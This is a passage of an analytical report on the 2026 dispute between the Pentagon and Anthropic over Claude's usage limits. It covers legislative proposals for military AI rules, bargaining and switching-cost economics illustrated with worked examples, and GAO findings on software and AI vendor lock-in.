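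Twenty-two former high-ranking military officials, some of them former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, opposed the designation, according to Newsday. As Lima-Strong and Hendrix summarise their brief, the officials thought the designation was retribution against a company that had displeased the civilian leadership, and feared it would damage the military's partnerships with technology companies and therefore its readiness. These objections concern how the government treats suppliers, so an officer could raise them and still believe that Anthropic should have signed.

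Former senior national security officials came a little closer to the argument from conscience. They wrote, in a passage reproduced by the Society for the Rule of Law, that the Department could drop Anthropic for a product it preferred but could not punish the company for "conscientious beliefs" about the dangers of its system. They did not say the beliefs were correct. Judge Lin later ruled that the penalties violated the First Amendment, while the appeals court upheld the designation under a different statute.

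Industry had money at stake. Trade associations for government contractors described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, said that members had to re-engineer products containing Claude, and feared similar treatment. Microsoft, an Anthropic partner, asked for a pause so that contractors would not have to change their products immediately. It hoped for a negotiated settlement and pointed out that the Department had reached terms with OpenAI. The Google employees were not entirely independent either, because Anthropic disclosed that Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least a tenth of its stock.

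According to KVIA, 149 former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". By their reasoning, the Department could have cancelled the agreement on February 27 and bought a model from a company that set no such limits.

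## The case that Congress, not contracts, should set the limits

If the Department had cancelled the agreement and replaced Claude with another model, Anthropic's two limits would no longer have applied on the classified networks, and Americans would have been no better protected from surveillance than before. Some lawyers and members of Congress conclude that a company's terms are too easily removed to serve as public rules. They also don't trust the executive to decide alone what "lawful" means, so they want legislation.

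The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) made this case in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, a week before Hegseth's deadline. He thought a company may turn down a customer, but also that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. If the Pentagon and Anthropic parted, the rules would depend on whichever vendor said yes to the Pentagon. He argued that only legislation creates "constraints that survive a change of AI supplier" or of president.

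Rozenshtein also asked readers to look beyond Trump and Hegseth. A future president might find that xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and people who cheered Anthropic's refusal might object to that one. The limits also involve trade-offs. Autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties among civilians and soldiers, and automated analysis of public information might reveal genuine threats. He thinks elected legislators should weigh these trade-offs.

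Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took a similar position in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. Even Michael appealed to Congress's authority when he refused, in remarks quoted by Lawfare, to let one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". But Congress had passed no substantive rules on which military uses of AI to allow, so in practice his position left most of the choice to the Department.

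### What a contract cannot do

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and uses the deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon to show the arrangement's weaknesses. They negotiated the deal in a few days and announced it hours after Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic. By March 2, after a user boycott and an open letter from technology workers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted new terms on X. These barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

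This resembles Anthropic's limit, but the clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the interpretation to the government. The word "intentionally" narrows the limit further. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign group's contacts and the answer included detailed profiles of Americans, the Department could say it had not intended to watch them.

The agreement also relies on the Department's own policy for autonomous weapons, which the Department can change, as Rozenshtein pointed out in a Lawfare podcast. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", but the public has not seen the full text, so it cannot judge how well that wording protects the company.

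If the government breaks a term, the supplier's remedies come late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover prototype agreements like Anthropic's from 2025, so a company with such an agreement has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to terminate the agreement, but by then the forbidden use has happened. When a model reaches the military inside an integrator's product, as Claude did, the relevant terms may be in a commercial agreement that the government never signed.

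The people a limit protects have even less recourse. Someone who is not a party to a government contract usually cannot sue to enforce it, and a person whose location history the Department analysed in breach of a supplier's terms would probably never find out. A statute does not automatically give that person a right to sue either, but it is public and applies whichever company supplies the model, and inspectors general and congressional committees can check the Department's conduct against it.

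Contracts do have the advantage of speed. OpenAI changed its surveillance term within days of the backlash.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main existing rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Department policy that dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Anthropic's limit covers much the same kind of weapon.

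The directive permits these weapons and does not require a person to approve each strike. The weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from review, including supervised ones that intercept missiles aimed at a crewed ship or base. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

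Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition. It is unclear, for example, whether a person who presses a button after two seconds satisfies it. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) adds that the Department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

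On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a memorandum that calls for the update and for rapid adoption of models from several vendors. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) adds that the memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The 2023 version was still the latest when Liang described the order that summer.

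The directive does not regulate domestic surveillance. It mainly covers weapons, whereas Claude's reported role in the war with Iran was to propose targets to people through Maven. An analyst who accepts a proposed target has not fired an autonomous weapon, even if the analyst gave the decision little thought.

Two earlier defence acts contain AI provisions that set policy and create oversight bodies but don't forbid the uses that Anthropic refused. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes a congressional statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decisions. The next year's act, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, created a steering committee on advanced AI and strengthened requirements to assess AI systems.

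### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17. She said "Congress is behind" in setting limits on AI (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). Her bill would ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. The last two bans would prohibit most of what Anthropic's limits prohibit.

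However, the defence secretary could waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than trained human operators doing similar work. This would give testers a way to measure the reliability Amodei worries about, but the secretary would decide when to grant a waiver.

Other members proposed broader rules. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate bills, and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July.

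| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Bars AI from nuclear launch and nuclear targeting, domestic surveillance and most fully autonomous weapons; allows delayed notice to Congress in some cases |
| RAIDA Act | Coons, Reed | Requires testing and certification; exempts some supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable", if Congress does not object |
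| HALO Act | Schiff | Makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires training and design that help operators understand a weapon's context; requires records of targeting decisions |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs | Requires human oversight of intentionally lethal uses; for five years, requires commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source; exempts missile defence |

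The exemption in the House bill would settle Michael's hypothetical about hypersonic missiles in advance, with no phone call to a supplier.

These bills matter mostly as possible text for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the NDAA that largely follows the RAIDA Act. The Republican majority had accepted that language into the draft before the committee debated it. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that this meant bipartisan agreement.

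Section 1647 of the Senate version would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene, or stop its use of force. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. The Department would have to test systems in realistic conditions and keep a record of failures and near misses. The Senate text also contains Slotkin's three bans, but not her waiver.

On domestic surveillance, though, Liang found the Senate text less specific than the other Democratic proposals. That is a serious weakness, because Amodei's argument that existing law falls short was strongest on surveillance. The committee also supported military AI, urging the Department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

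The House version gives the Department more discretion. Its section 1524 would require the Department to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility, testing and intervention, but would let it decide much of their content. The section would also extend the directive to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, so the directive would cover work like Claude's.

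*FY27 NDAA Advances with New A-10 Oversight* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the House committee backed right-to-repair measures, which help the military maintain equipment without depending on the manufacturer. These measures would do little about another source of lock-in, the retesting and new workflows that come with replacing an AI model.

The AI safeguards in the two versions Congress was considering restrict the Department but do not settle whether a supplier may ask for stricter limits of its own. The president's June memorandum went further on that question than the safeguards did, and in the opposite direction from what Anthropic wanted.

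None of these NDAA provisions was law in early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. A Senate motion to begin debate had failed on July 14, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because it needed 60 to pass. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust safeguards. By early December, negotiators were working on a compromise between the chambers but had not published the text, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA*. Any of the AI provisions could still be changed or dropped.

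### Delay, interpretation and the meantime

One objection is that Congress is too slow. In February the leaders of the Senate's armed services and defence spending panels wrote to both sides asking them to keep negotiating, but the letter arrived as the talks were about to end. The Council on Foreign Relations published a commentary containing the question "Where is Congress?" Hegseth's deadline for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts fell on July 8, two weeks before the House passed its bill.

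Setting the limits in the NDAA helps because Congress passes one almost every year and can correct its mistakes in the next. But it also ties AI limits to unrelated disputes. The House arranged to attach a contested bill on voter eligibility to this year's version, and since the 1977 fiscal year Congress has on average finished the defence act 45 days after the fiscal year began. A new frontier model can appear and become obsolete while legislators are still debating unrelated provisions.

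A statute would not end arguments about what the terms mean. The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons". Executive officials would apply the new law, sometimes in secret, as they did with the law on phone records.

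The Senate drafters partly met this objection by listing features that an engineer can check, such as a way for an operator to stop a weapon and a record of why the system chose a target. But they set no minimum time for a decision. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Just Security doubts that people who must approve hundreds of recommendations under such pressure can exercise independent judgment, even if the law gives them the final say.

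Someone has to set the limits while Congress debates. Rozenshtein's answer is that a company may decline the work and the Department may go elsewhere. This works if another supplier is ready, but it gives the public little protection if that supplier accepts every lawful use. A temporary limit in a contract can therefore be worth having even if it makes a poor permanent rule. Such limits would still have a purpose after Congress passed a statute, because a company could refuse a use that Congress had expressly allowed, though it would find it harder to argue that the law had failed to keep up.

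*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive obtain congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. At present, if Congress does nothing, the Department can go ahead with whatever it considers lawful. Under O'Keefe's rule it would have to wait, and officials who share Hegseth's view of military AI as a race would regard the delay itself as dangerous.

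## How switching costs and alternatives divide bargaining power

Until Congress settles the matter, the Department and its suppliers have to bargain over usage limits. Each of the three views on who should set the limits makes an assumption about that bargaining. Officials who warned of a private veto assumed that Anthropic had power over the Department. Anthropic's defenders replied that the Department could buy elsewhere, and Rozenshtein expected a company's terms to lapse as soon as another vendor said yes. Economic research on this kind of bargaining, which dates to the 1950s, suggests that each assumption can be correct at a different time, depending mostly on what it costs the customer to leave.

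### What each side gets if the talks fail

A party's outside option is what it gets if the negotiation fails. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out how much a better outside option should improve a party's deal. Suppose a deal gives the two sides x and y, and their outside options are a and b. Nash argued that rational bargainers will choose the deal that makes (x − a)(y − b) as large as possible. If they can pay each other in money, this means splitting the gain from the deal equally.

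Suppose the owner of a used truck won't sell for less than 60, and a buyer will pay up to 100. If they split the gain of 40 equally, the price is 80. If someone else then offers the owner 80, the gain from selling to the first buyer instead is only 20, and an equal split raises the price to 90, even though the owner never accepts the other offer.

Nash assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and fully knew each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither could affect the other's welfare without consent, which is false when a customer can punish its supplier.

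*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two sides who take turns making offers and want to settle because they are impatient or fear that the talks will collapse. As that pressure shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. But here a and b are what the two sides get while they are still bargaining, and an outsider's offer only sets a floor. The rival offer of 80 for the truck would not change the price, because the owner would have sold for 80 anyway, but an offer of 85 would raise it to 85.

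This second version fits the Department better because the Department kept using Claude under the existing limits during the dispute. A rival would have given the Department a lot of leverage if it was even slightly better than Claude after accounting for switching costs, and little if it was slightly worse.

### How a customer becomes locked in

Products that were interchangeable before a purchase can become very different to the buyer afterwards. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) attributed this to the costs of learning a new product and making the change, and to artificial costs such as losing a repeat-customer discount. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) noted that people incur learning costs only once for each product, but can incur transaction costs every time they switch. Analysts who have learned to work with two AI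 models can move between them easily, but the Department still has to test each new version.

In a simple case from Farrell and Klemperer, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Each firm would spend 50 a period serving the customer, and switching firms costs the customer 30. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge almost 80, because leaving would cost the customer 50 plus the switching cost. Both firms foresee this, so they compete for the first sale by cutting the price to 20. The customer pays 100 in total, the same as if switching were free.

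By this logic, a customer should demand compensation at the start for being locked in later. The Department could have done so when it first adopted Claude, whose terms already contained usage limits. But few buyers in 2024 could have judged how much compensation to demand for the limits, because nobody knew how capable the model would become or what the Department would want to do with it. Farrell and Klemperer warn that the simple case is misleading for a similar reason: contracts often cover only the present, while the parties trade over many years.

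Federal computer purchases offer some evidence that lock-in matters. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein, who found that in the 1970s agencies tended to buy mainframes from their existing vendor, even after he controlled for other reasons that vendor might suit them. Farrell and Klemperer caution that studies like this assume that buyers ignore how a purchase will affect their later choices.

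### Hold-up can come from either side

Hold-up means using the other side's sunk, relationship-specific investment to extract better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a publisher who rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner pays $1,500 a day to run the press, and the remaining $4,000 just covers the cost of buying and installing it. The next-best customer at that site would pay $3,500 a day.

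Once the press is in place, the publisher can find an excuse to cut the rent to a little over $3,500, saving almost $2,000 a day. The owner is better off accepting than losing the publisher. But if the publisher prints a daily newspaper and has no other press available that night, the owner can threaten to stop work unless the rent goes up. The threat can succeed even if stopping would break the contract, because a court would act too late to save the next edition.

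In *Transaction-Cost Economics*, Williamson (1979) explained why this exposure is often mutual. Many suppliers may compete for a contract, but the winner and the customer then invest in equipment and skills that are worth much less outside their relationship. The skills can be hard to replace. He quotes Michael Polanyi's account of a Hungarian factory that imported a machine for making light bulbs and went a year without producing a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

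The Department had built tools and working habits around Claude. Anthropic had spent 18 months on security vetting and developed Claude Gov for a small group of customers. Both had something to lose, but Anthropic was less exposed than the owner of the press because it could sell its ordinary models to other customers.

Anthropic's refusal is hard to call hold-up in the strict sense, because Klein and colleagues used the term for a party that unexpectedly fails to honour its contract, and Anthropic was keeping to its existing terms.

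Williamson offers the Department a stronger argument. Long contracts always have gaps, because nobody can foresee every event. When something unexpected happens, two parties who depend on each other can haggle over how to adapt, and a general promise to behave responsibly is not enforceable. Michael's hypothetical about hypersonic missiles describes such a gap. Each side wanted the right to decide what happens in cases the contract did not cover. Requiring the Department to ask for an exception would leave that decision to Anthropic, while an "all lawful uses" term would give it to the Department in advance.

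In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson argued that a buyer gains more from making a product itself as buyer and supplier grow more dependent on each other and the risk of costly disruption rises. A newspaper can bring printing in-house by buying a press, but the Department would have to train its own frontier model, which is a much larger undertaking.

### A worked example

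The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate what Claude was worth to anyone. An agency uses an AI model with a usage limit, which is worth 100 a year to it. A rival model with no limit is worth 105 a year. Both models have the same price, and if the agency switches, it pays a one-time switching cost at the start.

| | Switching cost of 30 | Switching cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
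| Value of staying for a year | 100 | 100 |
| Value of leaving, first year | 105 − 30 = 75 | 105 − 3 = 102 |
| Time to break even | 6 years | About 7 months |

With the higher switching cost, an agency planning one year ahead will stay, and would accept a price rise of up to 25 before leaving. With the lower switching cost, the agency gains within the year by leaving, so the incumbent would have to cut its price by at least 2 to keep the agency for that year.

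The developer of the incumbent model earns 10 from the contract. It would lose 25 by dropping the limit, because some staff would resign, some customers would leave and its reputation would suffer. If the agency insists, the developer refuses, because signing would leave it with 10 − 25 = −15 and refusing leaves it with zero.

Now suppose the government can penalize a developer that refuses. A penalty of 10 leaves the developer with −10, which is still better than signing. The developer signs only if the penalty is above 15.

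The government could also offer more money, but the developer would sign only if the contract earned it more than 25. One unit of penalty affects the developer's decision as much as one unit of extra contract value. If the agency cancels the contract, the developer loses only the 10 it brings in, but a penalty that drives off its other customers could cost it several times as much, and the developer can't avoid that penalty by walking away from the contract.

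Suppose also that removing the limit would make the incumbent model worth 105, the same as the rival. The agency would pay at most 5 to have the limit removed, while a developer that could keep the contract without removing it would want at least 25, so no payment would suit both. Bargainers of the kind Nash described would leave the limit in place and bargain over the contract price. A penalty above 15 can still get the limit removed, even though the developer loses more from the removal than the agency gains.

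These figures leave out the benefits and harms to everyone else, including the soldiers and citizens whom the limit might affect, so they are not enough to judge whether the limit is good policy.

Even if switching were free, the developer could sometimes keep its usage limit by offering the agency a discount. It could offer slightly more than 5 a year and still earn nearly 5, and an agency that cared only about the model's usefulness would accept. The Department objected on principle to a supplier setting limits, so a discount would probably not have helped Anthropic.

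### Why leverage from lock-in wears out

Lock-in protects a vendor's usage limit only while switching is expensive, and the customer can make switching cheaper. Suppose the agency spends 12 on standard interfaces and on testing the rival in advance, which lowers the switching cost from 30 to 3. Leaving then costs 15 in total, and the agency breaks even after three years instead of six.

An agency that expects no quarrel with its supplier has little reason to spend the 12, but it has much more reason once a supplier has refused it something important. The money may be well spent even if the agency never leaves, because the incumbent can no longer raise the price by 25. Klein and colleagues likewise expected that the publisher in their example might pay for a standby press that would otherwise not be worth having.

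*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes this kind of investment for the armed forces, through systems designed to let them replace the model inside. Hegseth's January memorandum had already called for much the same.

A customer that builds an alternative may also annoy its supplier. Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, tested this in a laboratory with the roles reversed, so that the seller could buy the alternative. A seller and a buyer had 100 to divide. The seller could first pay 10 for a fallback worth 25, 35 or 65, and the buyer then made a single offer. If both cared only about money, the seller would always buy the fallback and the buyer would offer no more than the fallback was worth.

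Buyers usually offered something extra, but the extra shrank as the fallback grew. Part of this decline occurred even when a computer chose the fallback at random. The researchers compared the random choices with deliberate ones and concluded that buyers resented a fallback of 65 but not the smaller ones. They added that the effect might be weaker between managers acting for large organisations. It was probably weak here, since Amodei had offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

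### Making a refusal or a threat believable

A developer that would lose 25 by giving in has a reason to refuse, but the customer also has to know this. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000 could make a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

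Dutta (2023) builds a formal theory on the same idea in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where a party's ability to commit comes from what it would lose by conceding. In the worked example, a developer that would lose only 5 by dropping the limit would sign and keep the other 5.

Developers can make it harder for themselves to back down by committing publicly. After Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience", signing would have embarrassed the company in front of its staff and customers. The two remaining limits also suited this tactic because they were matters of principle. Schelling thought that negotiators hold to a principle more convincingly than to a number, because they can always adjust a number slightly.

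He added that a negotiator can pledge a reputation only if others can see both the original position and the outcome. The public can see a developer refuse to sign a contract, but would not see it tolerate a breach on a classified network after signing. Reputation therefore gives a developer more reason to refuse a contract with bad terms than to enforce good terms it has already secured.

The Department had similarly limited its own ability to make concessions. Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. Schelling saw this constraint as an advantage for any negotiator with many other deals to protect. He also warned that both sides may commit to incompatible positions and then reach no deal, even if both would have preferred one.

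Vague wording sometimes lets the two sides end a deadlock, because each can say it kept its promise. OpenAI's surveillance term may have worked this way.

The government's threat to punish a developer for refusing also has a credibility problem. Once the developer has refused, punishing it does not bring the contract back, and the government may face lawsuits and lose a useful supplier. Schelling noted that people make such threats hoping never to carry them out. But a government that deals with many suppliers has a reason to follow through, because punishing one shows the others what happens if they refuse.

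The developer's decision also depends on whether it expects the penalty to survive in court. Suppose the penalty would cost the developer 40, but the developer thinks it has only a 30 percent chance of surviving. The expected loss is 12, less than the 15 the developer would lose by signing away its limit, so it refuses. At 50 percent, the expected loss is 20, so it signs. A ruling that changes those odds can decide whether a developer keeps its limit, even if the contract and the switching cost stay the same.

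Schelling also described threats that have little to do with the deal being negotiated. Two countries negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars might reach a different result if one threatened to raise another tariff as punishment. Ground rules that keep the other tariff out of the talks protect the weaker side. Laws that restrict the purposes of a penalty can protect a supplier in the same way, if courts enforce them in time.

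### What the example leaves out

Neither side in a real dispute knows how much the other stands to lose. Suppose the agency thinks the developer would lose 12 by dropping the limit, when it would actually lose 25. The agency will expect a penalty of just over 2 to secure agreement, and will be surprised when the developer refuses. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds it unclear whether Anthropic refused out of commitment, for commercial advantage or in the hope of a compromise. The Department would have had trouble telling these motives apart in advance.

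Domestic politics can make an agency leave even when the table's figures favour staying. Analysts lose a familiar tool, but other officials make the decision, and a defence secretary may gain politically by showing that no company can refuse him. Schelling described union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders cannot settle for less. Public statements by Trump and Hegseth may similarly have made it harder for the Department to back down. It removed Claude in about seven months, although officials had predicted massive disruption. Either it was planning many years ahead, or it valued freedom from the limit at far more than the 5 a year in the example.

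The figure of 25 also doesn't reflect disagreement among the developer's customers. Some prefer a cautious company, while a defence contractor may mainly want a supplier that the government will not ban. Concessions to one government can affect later talks with others.

Punishing a developer also affects the government's reputation. Other developers may respond by signing or by staying out of classified work. Klein and colleagues made the related point that private investors are wary of countries whose governments behave unpredictably. If enough developers stay away, a government could win one dispute but have fewer alternatives in the next.

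A state that both buys from a company and regulates it is the hardest case to fit into the example. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the Department's position as an assertion of sovereign authority and compares it with earlier decisions about Huawei and Kaspersky. On this reading, the government was setting a security rule, and a supplier had to comply or stay out. Governments need that power because a dangerous supplier would not agree to be excluded.

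An official who only wants better contract terms can use the same power. When a company loses its business after a failed negotiation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the official was acting on a security concern or pushing for better terms. If courts cannot tell either, or defer to the government when they are unsure, a developer has to assume that any refusal could lead to a security finding, and far fewer limits will be worth defending.

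## What government auditors found about lock-in

The worked example used made-up switching costs of 30 and 3. The best public evidence on real switching costs comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By 2012, GAO was warning agencies about technologies that could lock them into one product. Between 2023 and 2026, it published five reports on how the Department and other agencies buy software, cloud services and AI.

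In this work, GAO studied price and flexibility, not the limits suppliers place on how an agency may use a product. Its findings help explain why a customer like the Department has trouble leaving a supplier, but they have no bearing on whether Anthropic's limits were justified.

### How software vendors make leaving expensive

For *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), GAO interviewed cloud officials in the Army, Navy and Air Force, which had the Department's largest cloud budget requests. It also interviewed the staff of six computing projects, picked largely at random from small, medium and large ones. All three services and two of the six projects had run into licences that restricted their use of the cloud. The sample is too small to show how common such licences are across the Department, and GAO did not ask the vendors for their side.

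For *Cloud Computing* (2024), GAO randomly chose six civilian agencies of different sizes and examined 11 of their cloud projects. Five of the six reported restrictive licences.

One common practice is to charge a fee for running software on a competitor's cloud. Suppose a vendor sells an agency a database and offers to host it for 100 a year, while a rival cloud company would host it for 90. If the vendor charges an extra 15 for using the rival's servers, the rival's offer costs 105, and the agency stays with the vendor. Two vendors charged the Department such fees, and two civilian agencies also reported them. Other vendors allowed their software to run only on their own cloud or on the clouds of chosen partners.

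Conversion charges arise when an agency wants to move software it has already licensed from its own data centre to the cloud, and the vendor demands a fee or makes the agency buy the same licences again. Three civilian agencies had to buy licences twice, and one faced a conversion fee. Another kept an old system in its own data centre because moving it would have meant paying again.

With bundling, the vendor won't sell a program the agency needs unless the agency also buys programs it doesn't need. A rival that sells an alternative to one of those extra programs then has to compete with a version the agency has already paid for.

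One vendor sold the Department its first licences cheaply and then raised the price so far that later additions cost more than the original purchase. Prices followed the same pattern in Farrell and Klemperer's example, but the customer lost nothing overall because competing firms gave up the later profit in advance through low initial prices. The Department's officials said the project's lifetime cost had risen dramatically, so the early discount evidently did not make up for the later prices.

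Some purchases do not transfer to a new vendor. In 2024, one civilian agency was adding commercial clouds but still had to use a single vendor's hardware and software for its private cloud. It had chosen the hardware nearly ten years earlier, and the vendor did not let other companies' software run on it. Another agency had to pay to regain ownership of its own data when a contract ended.

### From 19 cents to 385 dollars

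A case from the 2023 audit of the Department shows how these restrictions can combine. Two vendors sold software that worked only with an earlier version of a third vendor's product. The third vendor let customers use that version only on its own cloud, but the Department's system was on a different one. Each product was usable by itself, but the Department could not run all three together on the cloud it used.

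It could buy licences through another of its existing agreements, but the price would rise from $0.19 a unit to more than $385, roughly two thousand times as much. A project team that seems to have had the same problem told GAO that dealing with it took more than eight months, and that the team eventually found a different agreement that met its needs. The staff time spent over those months is also a switching cost.

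Figures like these are rare in GAO's reports. The Department's officials described five kinds of cost increase but could not quantify any of them, and neither could civilian officials. One agency had not tracked the extra fees it was paying, and another was still asking the vendor what the fees would be.

The audits explain how lock-in happens much better than they measure its cost. That cost might be small. Officials at the five civilian agencies told GAO that they had encountered few restrictive licences and that the effects had not been significant. The agencies didn't track the cost, so their officials were not well placed to judge it small, but they would probably have noticed a ruinous one.

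### Lock-in without a restrictive term

One project team at the Department considered itself locked in even though it had encountered no restrictive licences, because it had built a large system around one company's cloud and moving it would have cost too much. Officials at several civilian agencies told GAO that they had also configured their software for particular cloud companies and could not afford to redo the work. The sixth civilian agency, the Office of Personnel Management, reported no restrictive practices, but it was consolidating its work on a single company's cloud, and GAO warned that it might be locking itself in.

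In a separate GAO report, *Cloud Computing* (2023), officials blamed lock-in less on fees for taking data out of a cloud than on staff who lacked the skills to work with another provider and services that only one provider offered. Members of Congress had suspected that the fees were keeping the Department from leaving, because cloud companies usually let customers put data in for free and charge them to take it out. Officials put the fees at less than 1 percent of known cloud spending, although the Department had no way to track them across all its offices. The Department committed about $3 billion to cloud contracts in fiscal year 2022, so 1 percent would be around $30 million.

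This fits the economists' account better than the list of licence terms does. A lawyer can find a fee in a contract and negotiate it away, but staff skills and custom configurations build up through ordinary use, and the customer creates most of them itself.

Agencies found ways to protect themselves from restrictive licences. All five that had encountered them had contracts with several cloud companies, and two avoided a vendor's restrictions by buying licences from someone else. Four of the Department's six projects reported no trouble with restrictive licences, and officials said this was because most of these teams had designed their systems for the cloud from the start and had no old licences to move.

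### What GAO found about buying AI

GAO asked about dependence on a single AI supplier before the Department came to rely on Claude. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it interviewed representatives of 13 companies with AI expertise and listed 31 factors the companies consider when acquiring AI. Several companies recommended holding regular competitions, keeping alternative vendors and limiting the use of proprietary software. One said it adopts an AI product only if at least one other vendor could supply an equivalent, and that it is very careful to avoid AI that runs on only one cloud. Four used escrow clauses, which give the customer access to the model's source code if the vendor goes bankrupt.

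The Department had no department-wide guidance on any of this. An official told GAO that work on the guidance had paused until the new Chief Digital and AI Officer had a clear plan. An Army official said that, in the meantime, each command could buy AI as it saw fit.

The Department would have had difficulty following the rule about a second vendor on classified networks in 2024 and 2025, when no other frontier model was available there. It would have had to wait, or pay to bring in a second model that it might never have needed.

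GAO returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), reviewing 13 AI purchases in depth. Four were at the Department and the rest were at the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. GAO also analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The 13 cases did not include Claude's classified work, and GAO mentioned the $200 million agreements of July 2025 only briefly.

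Officials at every agency complained of too few technical experts, unclear rights over data and intellectual property, slow purchasing, vague requirements, difficult testing and unpredictable prices. Several of these problems weaken a buyer's position before it signs a contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, for instance, used an existing contract to meet a deadline, and then found it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award.

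One of the 13 cases was Maven, the government programme that uses AI to spot potential targets in images. The Department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials later found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries because the contracts had not specified them. They wrote more detailed terms into later contracts and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases.

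The clearest figures come from the Army's XM-30 infantry combat vehicle. The Army wanted AI to improve the vehicle's targeting, and received proposals to license the software for around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials calculated that this would cost more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles, which implies a fleet of about 1,700. Over 20 years, the licences alone would cost more than $10 billion. The Army rejected those terms and began looking for a cheaper way to license the software.

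The Army could refuse fairly easily because it was not yet using the product across a fleet. If it had accepted, installed the software in 1,700 vehicles and trained the crews, switching to an equally good rival at the same price would have required new integration, testing and training. At a hypothetical $150,000 a vehicle, that would cost about $255 million. The first supplier could then charge up to that much more than the rival over the life of the fleet before the Army would save money by leaving. The Army would face some switching cost with any system it had built into a vehicle.

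A senior General Services Administration official gave GAO a different reason for caution. The official compared today's AI market to search engines in the early 2000s and said agencies should avoid committing to the equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, which Google soon overtook. Michael later made much the same point about relying on one model.

### What happened to the recommendations

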